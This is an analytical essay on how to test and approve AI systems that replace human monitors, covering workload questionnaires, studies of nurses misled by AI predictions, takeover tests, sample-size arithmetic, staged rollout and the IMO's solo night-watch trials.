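The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the participant rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and her own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high rating is bad on all six scales.

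She then sees the scales in 15 pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times she picks it, from 0 to 5. Here is an invented example for an operator who has just dealt with the leak.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 55 | 3 | 165 |
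| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | | 15 | 860 |

Her weighted score is 860 ÷ 15, or about 57. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which here gives 45. The two scores can differ this much for the same person and task, so a plan has to state which one it uses, and a comparison of two arrangements has to use the same one for both.

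If an operator has 100 quiet minutes and then 20 frantic ones, a single questionnaire rating at the end blends boredom and overload into a score that looks moderate. Investigators should get a separate rating for each period, for instance by pausing just before the fault to ask for the first one.

### Why these scores seldom decide

Neither measure has a known threshold, high or low, at which people start to miss emergencies, so a workload score of 57 can't be called safe or unsafe on its own. Workload can also be too low, as the locomotive simulation showed. If a new arrangement halves the score, it may have made the job easier, or it may have left the operator with too little to do to stay alert. People can also hide a problem by working harder to keep up their performance until they have no effort to spare.

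An operator who understands the situation may still fail to rescue it because they lack the time or the controls to act. Clear alarms and good procedures sometimes help a confused operator succeed.

The scores are most useful after a failure. If three crews miss the silent leak, low awareness and low workload suggest that they stopped watching. If awareness is low and workload is high, other tasks probably distracted them. If awareness is good, they saw the leak and failed to act, so the investigators should look at the procedures or the chain of command. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the miss rate alone cannot distinguish them.

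The NRC does leave room for a stronger use of these measures. Its objectives for validation include effective situation awareness and workload that balances "vigilance and personnel burden", and an applicant could label either as pass/fail if it can justify the limit. The argument for doing so is that measuring awareness can reveal a weakness before any crew fails. Suppose the present crews answer 80% of the questions correctly and the smaller crews with the AI system answer 55%, but both groups stop every leak. An approval body should not ignore that gap, but it also shouldn't reject the system on that basis alone, since the smaller crews may no longer need the missing knowledge. The sensible response is to run harder scenarios in which that knowledge would matter and see which crews fail.

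### Faults in the test and the traces they leave

People who know they are in a test expect something to happen. They check instruments more often than they do at work, notice the fault sooner, and report things that aren't there. The clearest sign of this is a high rate of false alarms in runs where nothing goes wrong. Another is that participants all respond to the first fault of the day at least as quickly as to later ones, although the first should surprise them most. Investigators can also compare how often participants open a particular display in the simulator with the logs from the real control room. If they open it every three minutes in the test but every fifteen at work, the test overstates how attentive they will be on duty.

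Participants may also have a stake in the result. The NRC warns that some will want to produce a particular outcome, please the investigators or excel because someone is watching. Monitors who expect to lose their jobs to an AI system have reason to do well without it and badly with it, while staff who volunteered for the project may have reason to do the opposite. This bias tends to show most in the measures participants can easily control. If questionnaires strongly favour one arrangement but the simulator's records show hardly any difference, the investigators should trust the records and find out why the questionnaires differ.

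Choosing a pass mark after seeing the data is harder to detect from outside. Suppose six crews take 48, 55, 61, 64, 70 and 88 seconds to isolate a leak. Four crews fail if the limit is 60 seconds, and all six pass if it is 90. If the engineers had calculated beforehand that the pump would fail after 75 seconds, one crew would fail and the design would need fixing. A reviewer should be suspicious when the limit sits just above the slowest result, when the report gives no engineering reason for it, or when it differs from the limit in the original plan. The NRC makes this practice harder by reviewing the scenarios, measures and criteria before the tests if the applicant submits its plan first, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to submit a draft protocol.

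Manufacturers can also explain failures away as "test artifacts", meaning errors caused by conditions that would not occur in real use. The FDA accepts that some errors are test artifacts, but it warns that many such explanations suggest the test disturbed participants' behaviour too much, and that the manufacturer may need to run it again.

Even honest designers make poor observers because they know what the participant is supposed to do next. They may glance at the right screen, answer a question too helpfully, or record a late response as good enough. The NRC therefore requires a validation team whose members never worked on the design, although they may belong to the same company. Signs of this problem include observers' ratings that are consistently better than the simulator's records, or crews that do better when a particular person runs the session. As a check, independent observers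 can rate the video recordings without knowing which arrangement the crew was using. This is difficult when the AI system is visible on screen, but they can still rate without knowing the outcome.

Short sessions miss the decline in attention that long watches cause. Mackworth's volunteers lost much of their accuracy after half an hour, so a 40-minute run with a fault in the tenth minute tests people at their best. In such runs, detection stays flat from the first event to the last, and everyone rates their workload as moderate, without the very low ratings a dull night would produce. Short runs therefore favour any arrangement that leaves people with less to do. The NRC asks for fatigue situations such as night shifts only "to the extent possible", so applicants have room to omit them.

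Investigators have good reason to keep sessions short, because long ones take so much simulator time. If 108 crews each worked one 12-hour night with a single fault near the end, the test would take 1,296 hours, or 54 days of continuous running, and would yield only 108 events. As suggested for rare events, investigators can run many shorter sessions and use a few full nights to correct the results. They need full nights with the present crew as well as with the AI system, because performance may drop by a quite different amount when the AI does most of the watching.

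## Testing whether the remaining staff catch the AI's failures

Once an AI system does most of the monitoring, the remaining staff are the main protection against its mistakes, so investigators have to make the system fail while those staff are on duty. Two kinds of failure need separate tests. In the first, the system gives staff wrong information, for instance by tagging a deteriorating patient as low risk, and the nurse reading its output has to doubt it. In the second, the system misses a problem, such as a falling water level, while the operator is busy with other work. The operator then has to notice that something is wrong without being told and work out what the plant is doing. Staff could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, and a combined score would hide the difference.

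### A wrong output that somebody is reading

The Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab at Ohio State University has been developing a method for the nurse's situation since 2020. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method measures how well people and a machine perform together as the work gets harder. Investigators collect cases on which the AI's output ranges from good to badly misleading. They give the cases to people working with the AI and to people working without it, and score the results separately for each level of AI performance.

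They then plot performance against difficulty, with one line for each arrangement. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which presents Ohio State University's method to industry, calls the arrangement of people with the AI brittle if its line falls steeply at some point. The lab also wants to use these graphs to predict performance in untested situations. Those predictions are harder to support, because the trend across a few tested cases may not continue beyond the hardest one.

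Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods ran their largest test of this kind with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Most of the lab's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

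All the displays showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The investigators compared four versions:

- no AI assistance
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations.

The researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

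These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their ratings of emergencies and other cases without AI. They don't measure the share of emergencies missed, so a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose that, without AI, participants give an emergency patient an average rating of 7 and a stable patient 4, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers the emergency patient's rating by 3 points, to 4, the loss is 100%, and participants are no more worried about this patient than they would be about a stable one without AI. A loss of 120% lowers the rating to 3.4, and a gain of 60% raises it to 8.8.

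These results weaken the hope that a person and an AI system with different weaknesses will cover for each other. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy without AI, but when participants saw a misleading prediction for one of those cases, they consistently misjudged it too. Under Strigini and colleagues' formula, two monitors whose errors rarely coincide should make a strong pair, so investigators who had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would have predicted a much better result than the pair achieved.

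### Why the results need separate scores

Here is an invented example for a ward where nurses must catch emergencies with the help of an AI system.

| AI output on the emergency | Share of emergencies | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 80% | 96% |
| Vague | 7% | 80% | 78% |
| Wrong ("low risk") | 3% | 80% | 40% |
| All emergencies | 100% | 80% | 93% |

On average, the AI system cuts missed emergencies from 20% to 7%, but when its output is wrong, misses rise from 20% to 60%. Morey and colleagues argue that averaging hides rare but severe errors like these, and that investigators should separately examine cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails.

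An approval body should ask for both the average and the separate rows, along with evidence for the shares. If the shares in the table are right and every missed emergency does the same harm, patients on this ward are much safer with the AI system, and it would be wrong to reject it because of the third row. But the average holds only for this mix of cases. If the ward starts to admit patients unlike those in the training data, and the share of wrong outputs rises to 40% while the share of vague ones stays at 7%, nurses with the AI will catch only 72% of emergencies, fewer than without it. The approval body can calculate this only if it has the separate rows.

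### How far to trust the nurse study

Nearly all the participants were students, most of them undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how strongly experienced staff would follow a bad prediction. Experience may not help much. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which reviews earlier research while developing a questionnaire, reports that both experts and novices become complacent. Morey and colleagues also say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes.

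A more serious limit is that the study's ratings, around 4,600 in all, concern only ten patients, so very few cases may have had the best or the most misleading predictions. The study is enough to show that a misleading prediction can do great harm, but not to estimate how much harm a hospital should expect from this software over a year.

Participants also rated their concern without having to act on it. A nurse on a real ward can look at the patient and ask a colleague, which might correct a bad first impression. But she also has many other tasks, and a low rating may mean that she never checks on the patient. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

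Critics also object to the cost. Morey and colleagues admit that the method is expensive and slow compared with automated tests of an algorithm, and that it takes considerable planning and expertise, but they call it "currently the only reliable method" for predicting how people and AI will work together. They are developing software for building test cases and a guide to simpler analyses, so that developers can test early, before changing the system becomes too expensive.

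The reply is convincing about tests of the algorithm alone, which could not have revealed what happened to these participants. The claim that this method is the only reliable one goes further than the evidence, because the article does not compare the method's predictions with what later happened on any ward. The researchers also have a stake in the method. Still, having a nurse review ten cases on a screen costs far less than running a control-room simulator for a night, and an applicant who calls even the review too expensive has a weak case.

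### Failure while nobody is following closely

A takeover test suits the operator's situation. The AI system works properly for a long period while the participant does the other work she would have on duty. Then the system fails without warning. Investigators record when she notices, when she takes the first correct action and when the process is safe again. They also score how well she handled the failure, because a driver, for example, might grab the wheel within a second but swerve into the next lane. A comparison group that does the monitoring by hand faces the same event.

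The test failure has to be as hard to notice as a real one. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that many aircraft accidents have happened partly because pilots failed to notice unexpected, inconspicuous events away from the centre of their gaze. When the AI fails, a screen that continues to show plausible normal values is much harder to spot than one that goes blank, so a test that includes only blank screens will make the staff look better at catching failures than they are.

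Investigators also need to vary how much time people have to respond. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies failures by how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. The researchers tested how drivers detected and steered out of failures across a wide range of these times, in good conditions and under extra mental load. A test of control-room staff could similarly grade faults by the time until a pump fails or a tank overflows. If every fault in the test allows ten minutes, nearly everyone will pass, and investigators won't learn how staff perform when they have only two.

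Investigators also shouldn't assume they know what people do during the quiet period. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on people who supervise partly automated cars. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some found an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. A plant or hospital therefore has to measure how its own staff spend the quiet hours and reproduce that in the test.

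### An experiment with simulated air traffic

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) trained 204 students to each control a simulated airspace sector that usually held about eight aircraft. The students accepted aircraft into the sector, handed them off at the other side, and watched for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude.

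Half of the students had automation that highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and they decided whether to intervene. The other half had automation that resolved conflicts by itself, by telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. Each student worked three half-hour sessions with ten conflicts in each. In both groups, the automation failed to deal with the same two conflicts per session, and the student had to find and resolve them.

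The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. But students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed the simulation used, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. However, students with the simpler automation gave more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely.

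The researchers also paused the task every three minutes to ask about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement, hoping to predict who would miss a failure. When students rated their workload one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the AI had missed soon afterwards. When their trust rose, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve one. In an earlier study by the same group, responses had been slower when trust rose, and several of that study's other findings also failed to repeat. Supervisors therefore cannot yet rely on self-ratings to tell when an operator is about to miss something.

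The failures in this experiment came one at a time, but somebody who supervises several automated systems will sometimes face two at once. Suppose one person covers eight units, each of which needs her about once in an eight-hour shift, and each call takes 20 minutes. While she handles one call, there is about a 25% chance that another unit will need her, so about two calls per shift will overlap. The number could be much higher, because a storm or a faulty software update can hit several units together. A test with only single failures would leave out a situation she would face on most shifts.

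### Whether more automation makes takeover harder

Griffiths and colleagues compared two degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work the automation does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates the idea with alarms. A master alarm signals only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the event has a higher degree of automation, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still. Software that carries out the response without the operator's approval has the highest degree of the four.

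Many researchers expect each increase in the degree of automation to improve performance while the automation works and to harm it more when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

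Few of those experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the ranking by degree of automation and the ranking by performance, where +1 means the rankings agree completely and −1 means they are opposite. The average correlation was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance when people had to take the task back after a failure, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Treating non-significant differences as ties may understate these effects.

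The effect was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from presenting information to choosing the action. In those experiments, the correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This suggests that people recover better if they still make the decisions themselves. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a failure, so it is a weak basis for a design rule.

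Most of the 18 experiments also used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested the idea with expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The operators used versions of a computerised procedure system with different degrees of automation. With more automation, they handled a fault no worse and had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

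Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment tested a fault in the plant rather than a failure of the automation. A valve failed to close, while the procedure system kept working. Automation that helps people deal with faults could well improve their response to a valve fault, but this is little evidence of what happens when the automation breaks down. The awareness measure tested whether operators could identify the important readings, which they can do without knowing the current values. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings showed signs of the lumberjack effect.

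The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it applies to any test of the remaining staff. A plant could run dozens of accident scenarios in which the AI system works perfectly and learn nothing about how its crew handles an AI failure. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and they say the question is still open for real workplaces. An applicant therefore can't cite either side instead of running a test with its own staff.

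### Only the first failure is a surprise

Once the AI system is in use, most staff will never have seen it fail dangerously. A 2021 National Academies presentation says that the typical user never encounters an automation failure with a frequency of 0.1%. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* says that operators of systems that fail only once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure and trust the system too much.

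A test participant is in that state only until the first failure. After that, she knows that the system can fail and what a failure looks like, and she watches more closely. Researchers who studied silent vehicle failures warn that repeating a few types of failure can give participants enough practice to bias their responses. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* shows that a single failure can sharply change attitudes. Pedestrians in a virtual-reality simulation used a display on a vehicle's exterior to decide when to cross. The display worked 18 times and failed the 19th, and in the trials where it failed, average trust in the vehicle was below 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 10.

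The students in Griffiths and colleagues' study met six failures in 90 minutes of work. The results combine all six, so they apply to people who have learned that their automation misses one conflict in five. An experienced controller whose software has worked for three years might take far longer to notice the same conflict.

A test of how people respond to a surprise failure can use only one event per participant. With a 5-point margin and a 90% detection rate, it needs 566 participants per arm, compared with 108 if each participant supplied ten events. If people catch only 70% of first failures, it needs 1,319 per arm, and no nuclear operator could supply that many crews.

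Even if surprise doesn't matter, later failures shown to the same person also add less information than the first. In Griffiths and colleagues' statistical model, differences between students accounted for about 37% of the variation in whether they resolved a missed conflict, so six missed conflicts shown to one student gave only as much information as two or three independent ones.

Investigators can reduce the number of participants in several ways, each with a drawback. A 10-point margin reduces each arm to 142 participants, but it would let missed failures double from 10% to 20%. Measuring response time instead of a yes-or-no result uses more of the information in each event. Investigators would need about 75 people per group, with six failures each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in response time as large as the one between the two air-traffic groups. With one failure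 each, they would need about 250 per group, because a single response time is much noisier than an average of six. The estimate of 250 assumes the difference is the same size at the first failure, which may be wrong.

Investigators can also use a fixed limit instead of a comparison. If 59 participants each face one unannounced failure and all respond in time, investigators can be 95% confident that the rate of late responses is below 5%. One late response in 20 emergencies would be acceptable only if there were a second safeguard.

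Participants can face more failures after the first, as long as investigators report those results separately. Suppose there are 240 participants and six types of failure. Each type can come first for 40 people, and everybody then works through the other five. The first failures show how people respond when surprised, and the later ones show which types are hard to spot even for someone who is looking. If people do nearly as well on the first failure as on the later ones, surprise matters little in this workplace. If they do far worse on the first, judging the arrangement on all the failures together would overstate how safe it is.

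Investigators should run the first failures close together so that later crews don't hear about them in advance, and ask afterwards whether anybody knew a failure was coming.

### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Designers often propose that the AI should explain its output so that people can see when it is wrong. In the nurse study, adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told the university that it "swept everything else away". Annotations alone helped less than predictions when they were good and did less harm when they were bad. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) concludes that explainable AI is not a guaranteed fix.

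Telling operators in advance how and when the software tends to go wrong may work better than highlighting data beside each output. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research suggesting that people are more likely to become complacent about a highly reliable aid if nobody explains its behaviour. Investigators could compare the two approaches by giving one group of participants the briefing, another the highlighted data and a third neither.

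The nurse study also gives reason to doubt that showing the AI's confidence helps. The software gave its prediction as a percentage, so participants could see whether it rated an emergency as very likely or only fairly likely, but this did not protect them when the prediction was badly wrong. A confidence display can help only if the software is usually less confident when it is wrong, which investigators can check from recorded cases before they recruit anyone. If its worst errors come with high confidence, the display will probably make people follow them more readily.

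Training people by letting them experience failures looks more promising, although the evidence is indirect. Experiencing one failure makes people better at catching the next. This makes it hard to measure how they respond to a first failure, but it is the improvement a trainer wants. In Wolfe and colleagues' visual-search experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets also helped people keep catching rare ones. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so they can't show whether it reduces the harm from a breakdown. Participants may also learn to spot only the failures they practised on, so the test must use different ones.

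Making failures more frequent would help staff catch them, but only to a limited extent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand.

The best-supported change is to leave people some of the decisions. Evidence for this comes from the meta-analysis and from the faster responses in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment. It gives up some of the benefit of automation, since people have more work and may raise more false alarms. An employer that wants nobody on watch can't use this approach, and needs to show by testing that staff can take over when they haven't been monitoring.

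Investigators should test any remedy on cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong. A warning that makes nurses ignore the software would protect them from its worst predictions, but they would also lose the 53% to 67% improvement from its best ones. Investigators should also measure false alarms, since people who distrust a system may intervene when nothing is wrong.

Suppliers will often prefer to fix the errors the test revealed in the software. Morey and colleagues argue that such patches are not enough, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. They would put the effort into helping staff recognise and recover from unexpected failures. A supplier should still fix a known error, but if staff then pass the same scenarios, the result shows only that the software no longer fails in them. The retest needs new failures, chosen by people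 who had no part in the repair, and participants who haven't seen the system fail.

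## Deciding on approval, introducing the system in stages and retesting

After the tests, an approval body can refuse the replacement arrangement, approve it, or approve it within stated conditions. It should write down which results lead to which decision before anyone sees the data, for the same reason that it sets the margin in advance. The table below shows such rules for an invented case in which the present monitors catch 90% of critical events and the margin is 5 percentage points. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals and assume that events are independent.

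| Result | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | Replacement catches 89% of 1,100 events. The interval runs from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 3.6, and no scenario breaks its own limit | Approve the first live stage |
| Pass on average, failure in one scenario | Same overall score, but the replacement catches 60 of 100 silent leaks and the present crews catch 90 | Refuse, or approve within conditions that deal with silent leaks, after a retest under those conditions |
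| Inconclusive | Replacement catches 88% of 300 events. The interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 7 | Do not approve yet; run a larger test |
| Clear loss | Replacement catches 81% of 1,100 events. The interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a loss of 11.9 | Refuse |

The second row will cause the most argument. The replacement caught 979 events and the present crews caught 990, so the applicant can say that it passed. The replacement also did slightly better than the crews on everything except silent leaks. But only the remaining staff can stop a silent leak, so an applicant who wants approval based on the average should have to show that silent leaks are as rare at the plant as in the test and no more harmful than other leaks.

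The approval body also has to allow for bad luck. If a good arrangement has a 10% chance of appearing bad in any one scenario, it has a 47% chance of appearing bad in at least one of six. The plan should therefore name the few scenarios that the arrangement must pass, and test those with more events than the rest. If the arrangement fails one of them, the applicant can retest with new participants, but the failure stands until the arrangement passes the retest.

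A regulator can attach conditions to an approval, as the NRC did when it accepted a three-operator control room for NuScale's small reactors. A condition is useful only if an inspector can check that the plant obeys it and if it changes the test result that caused the concern. A condition that "operators must remain vigilant" meets neither requirement. An inspector can easily check that a second operator is present between midnight and six, but the applicant should still repeat the silent-leak test with two operators, because both may trust the AI system and miss the leak.

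An inconclusive result leaves the burden of proof on the applicant. But waiting can also do harm, particularly where the present monitors miss many emergencies. In that case, the approval body could let the AI system work alongside the monitors without removing any of them. This may catch more emergencies immediately, but monitors who can see the system's alarms may start to rely on them, so the effects of this change also need to be checked.

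### Three stages after the simulator

A system that clearly passes in a simulator may still behave differently with real sensors, real patients and ordinary staff. A cautious employer therefore removes human monitors in stages, each of which it can reverse.

| Stage | Who watches | Entry criteria | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The present monitors, with full responsibility. The AI system records its output and shows it to nobody on duty | Simulator tests passed; final version of the software; a method for finding out later which events really happened | Switch the AI system off. Nobody's work has changed |
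| Partial removal | The AI system with fewer monitors, for example on day shifts only or in half of the units | Misses and false alarms within their limits in shadow operation; remaining staff tested on AI failures; triggers for going back written down | Former monitors are still employed and licensed, and can return by the next shift |
| Full removal | The AI system, with remaining staff who have other work | A fixed period of partial removal within the limits, including nights and staged AI failures; equipment for manual watching still in place | Former monitors practise regularly and can return within a stated time. Until they arrive, the process slows or stops |

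Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose a similar process for hospitals. A system first goes through a silent test. Each monitoring measure then has a named person responsible for it, a limit agreed beforehand, and a response ranging from restricting the system to withdrawing it. They present these controls as safeguards for others to test and admit there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

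A limit on misses can be reached by chance even when the system is performing as expected. Suppose the employer seeds 20 events a month during partial removal, the expected miss rate is 10%, and five or more misses in a month bring the monitors back. If the miss rate is still 10%, there is about a 4% chance of reaching the limit in any month and a 41% chance of reaching it at least once in a year. If the miss rate has risen to 25%, the limit has a 59% chance of being reached in the first month and an 83% chance within two. A manager who has brought back the monitors for nothing will want to loosen the limit, so it is better to start with a smaller response, such as returning one monitor to the night shift while investigators seed more events.

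### What shadow operation cannot show

Shadow operation measures false alarms well because uneventful moments are plentiful. A monitor who makes 1,000 checks a shift would complete the 29,800 needed for a half-point margin in about 30 shifts, although checks on the same patient are not independent. Measuring missed emergencies takes far longer. The best paired design described earlier needed 189 critical events, which would take almost two years to occur on a ward with two emergencies a week.

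Some events also never appear in the recording because the monitors prevent them. For example, a nurse sees a sedated patient's breathing slow down and repositions him, so his oxygen level never falls. If the AI system hadn't raised an alarm by then, the recording can't show whether it would have done so 20 seconds later, in good time, or missed the problem.

Other events go uncounted because neither the human monitor nor the AI system catches them. Suppose there are 100 emergencies, the nurse and the AI system each miss 10, and 5 of those are missed by both. If the hospital learns only of emergencies that at least one of them caught, it will count 95, and each will appear to have caught about 95% instead of 90%. Seeding events in a copy of the data reduces this problem, as does following patients up afterwards, which screening programmes do to find cancers that appear between appointments.

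The larger gap concerns the staff, because the monitors in shadow operation have full responsibility and no help, so they watch as they always have. They don't rely on the AI system, haven't lost track of the situation because of it, and never have to take over from it. Even a year of excellent shadow results therefore gives no information about the problems described under testing the remaining staff. Showing the monitors the system's output doesn't solve this, because a nurse who will be blamed for a missed emergency has more reason to check the system than one whose hospital has told her that it does the watching.

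Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a case that shows what a silent test can miss. A language model advised clinicians in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, and reviewers later found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these, 67 appeared in the final notes. A silent test could have found the harmful recommendations but not how many would reach the notes, because that depended on what clinicians did with the advice. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, though that doesn't rule out a small harm.

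### One pair of eyes at night

Shipping has already tried to remove a human monitor through live trials. On a merchant ship, an officer navigates, and at night a second person keeps a lookout. In 1991, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, issued guidelines for trials with the officer as the only lookout in darkness. About thirty ships took part, according to AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials*, a trade-press article. The initial results indicated that one watchkeeper gave "at least the same degree of safety and pollution prevention" as the usual arrangement.

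The IMO stopped the trials of single-person night watches anyway. AJOT reports that a June 1996 circular called on governments to discontinue them indefinitely, and attributes the ban to concern that a single watchkeeper would make navigation less safe. MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*, written while the trials were still under way, says they had been dropped the year before under pressure from several member states, then revived until the end of 1997, when governments were to study the results and reconsider the STCW treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. Although the two accounts differ, the ban prevailed, and ships still need a second person on watch at night.

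Thirty ships could not provide much evidence, although shipowners can fairly complain that governments overruled it. Suppose each ship sailed 200 nights with a sole lookout, 6,000 nights in all, without an accident. By the rule of three, that excludes only accident rates above one in 2,000 nights, or one accident per ship every ten years. A large increase in collisions could have gone undetected. The trials were also unlikely to show what happens after several years, when a lone officer has become used to uneventful watches.

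Later accidents give some support to the IMO's caution. In MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), the UK's marine accident investigators counted 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since June 2009, when rules first required an alarm that detects an incapacitated officer. In 20 of them, the officer was the sole watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, or somebody had disabled the alarm, or both. Nobody knows how many ships sail that way without an accident, so the figure doesn't give the risk of one. It does show that crews leave out the second person even where the rules require one, and that the alarm is easy to disable. An earlier notice from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), issued after the loss of a container ship, strongly advised against a sole lookout in darkness.

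The Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping asked the IMO to revoke the ban, arguing in 2023 that new detection technology "may possibly surpass human detection capabilities". The Dutch shipowners' association added that the second person could work by day instead, which would reduce stress on the crew. AJOT's article relies heavily on a company that sells such technology, and the company's founder said that AI had "disproven" the old concerns. Better detection addresses only some of those concerns, because the second person can also notice that the officer has fallen asleep, as a conductor can with a locomotive engineer.

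In February 2025, the IMO sub-committee on training and watchkeeping agreed that the existing STCW rule on conducting trials applies to autonomous ships, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)*. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, worked with Mexico and Nigeria that June on a paper proposing precautions for trials in which technology replaces the second lookout at night, according to the institute's *IMO's Maritime Safety Committee* (2025).

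### The rules for autonomous ships in 2026

The IMO has since adopted a code for ships controlled by computers or by people ashore. The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Its standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", so it compares the new arrangement with the old one. The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

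An "experience-building phase" separates the two versions of the code, during which governments apply the voluntary version and report what they learn. The committee agreed to this phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to design it, and a session in December 2026 is due to take it up. The committee also deferred to that phase a Saudi proposal to cover how people interact with the automation. Under the code, governments "may", but need not, consider the STCW standards on training and watchkeeping for people who control ships from an operations centre ashore. Governments can also treat such a centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, though one delegation objected that there was too little operating experience to decide this.

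The December session is supposed to produce a reporting template. If governments report only accidents, the phase will, like the trials of the 1990s, record too few events to reveal a loss. If they also report near misses, seeded targets and how long people ashore took to respond when the automation failed, a modest number of ships could yield useful evidence before the rules become binding.

### When the way back closes

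Every fallback in the table of stages assumes that former monitors can still do the job. The best-known evidence that they may not be able to is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether it used the software.

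The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

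If lost skill explains the drop, the loss happened quickly and despite regular practice, since nearly half of the examinations after the change were still done without AI. In that case, one manual shift a month may be too little to maintain former monitors' skills.

The study can't establish that explanation, however. It did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the change, and it had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without exposure to the software. The centres also became much busier, with 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. In the examinations that used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. That could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that the software only partly made up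 for a real loss of skill. With 19 doctors, a change in a few of them could account for much of the result, and three months is too short to show whether it lasts.

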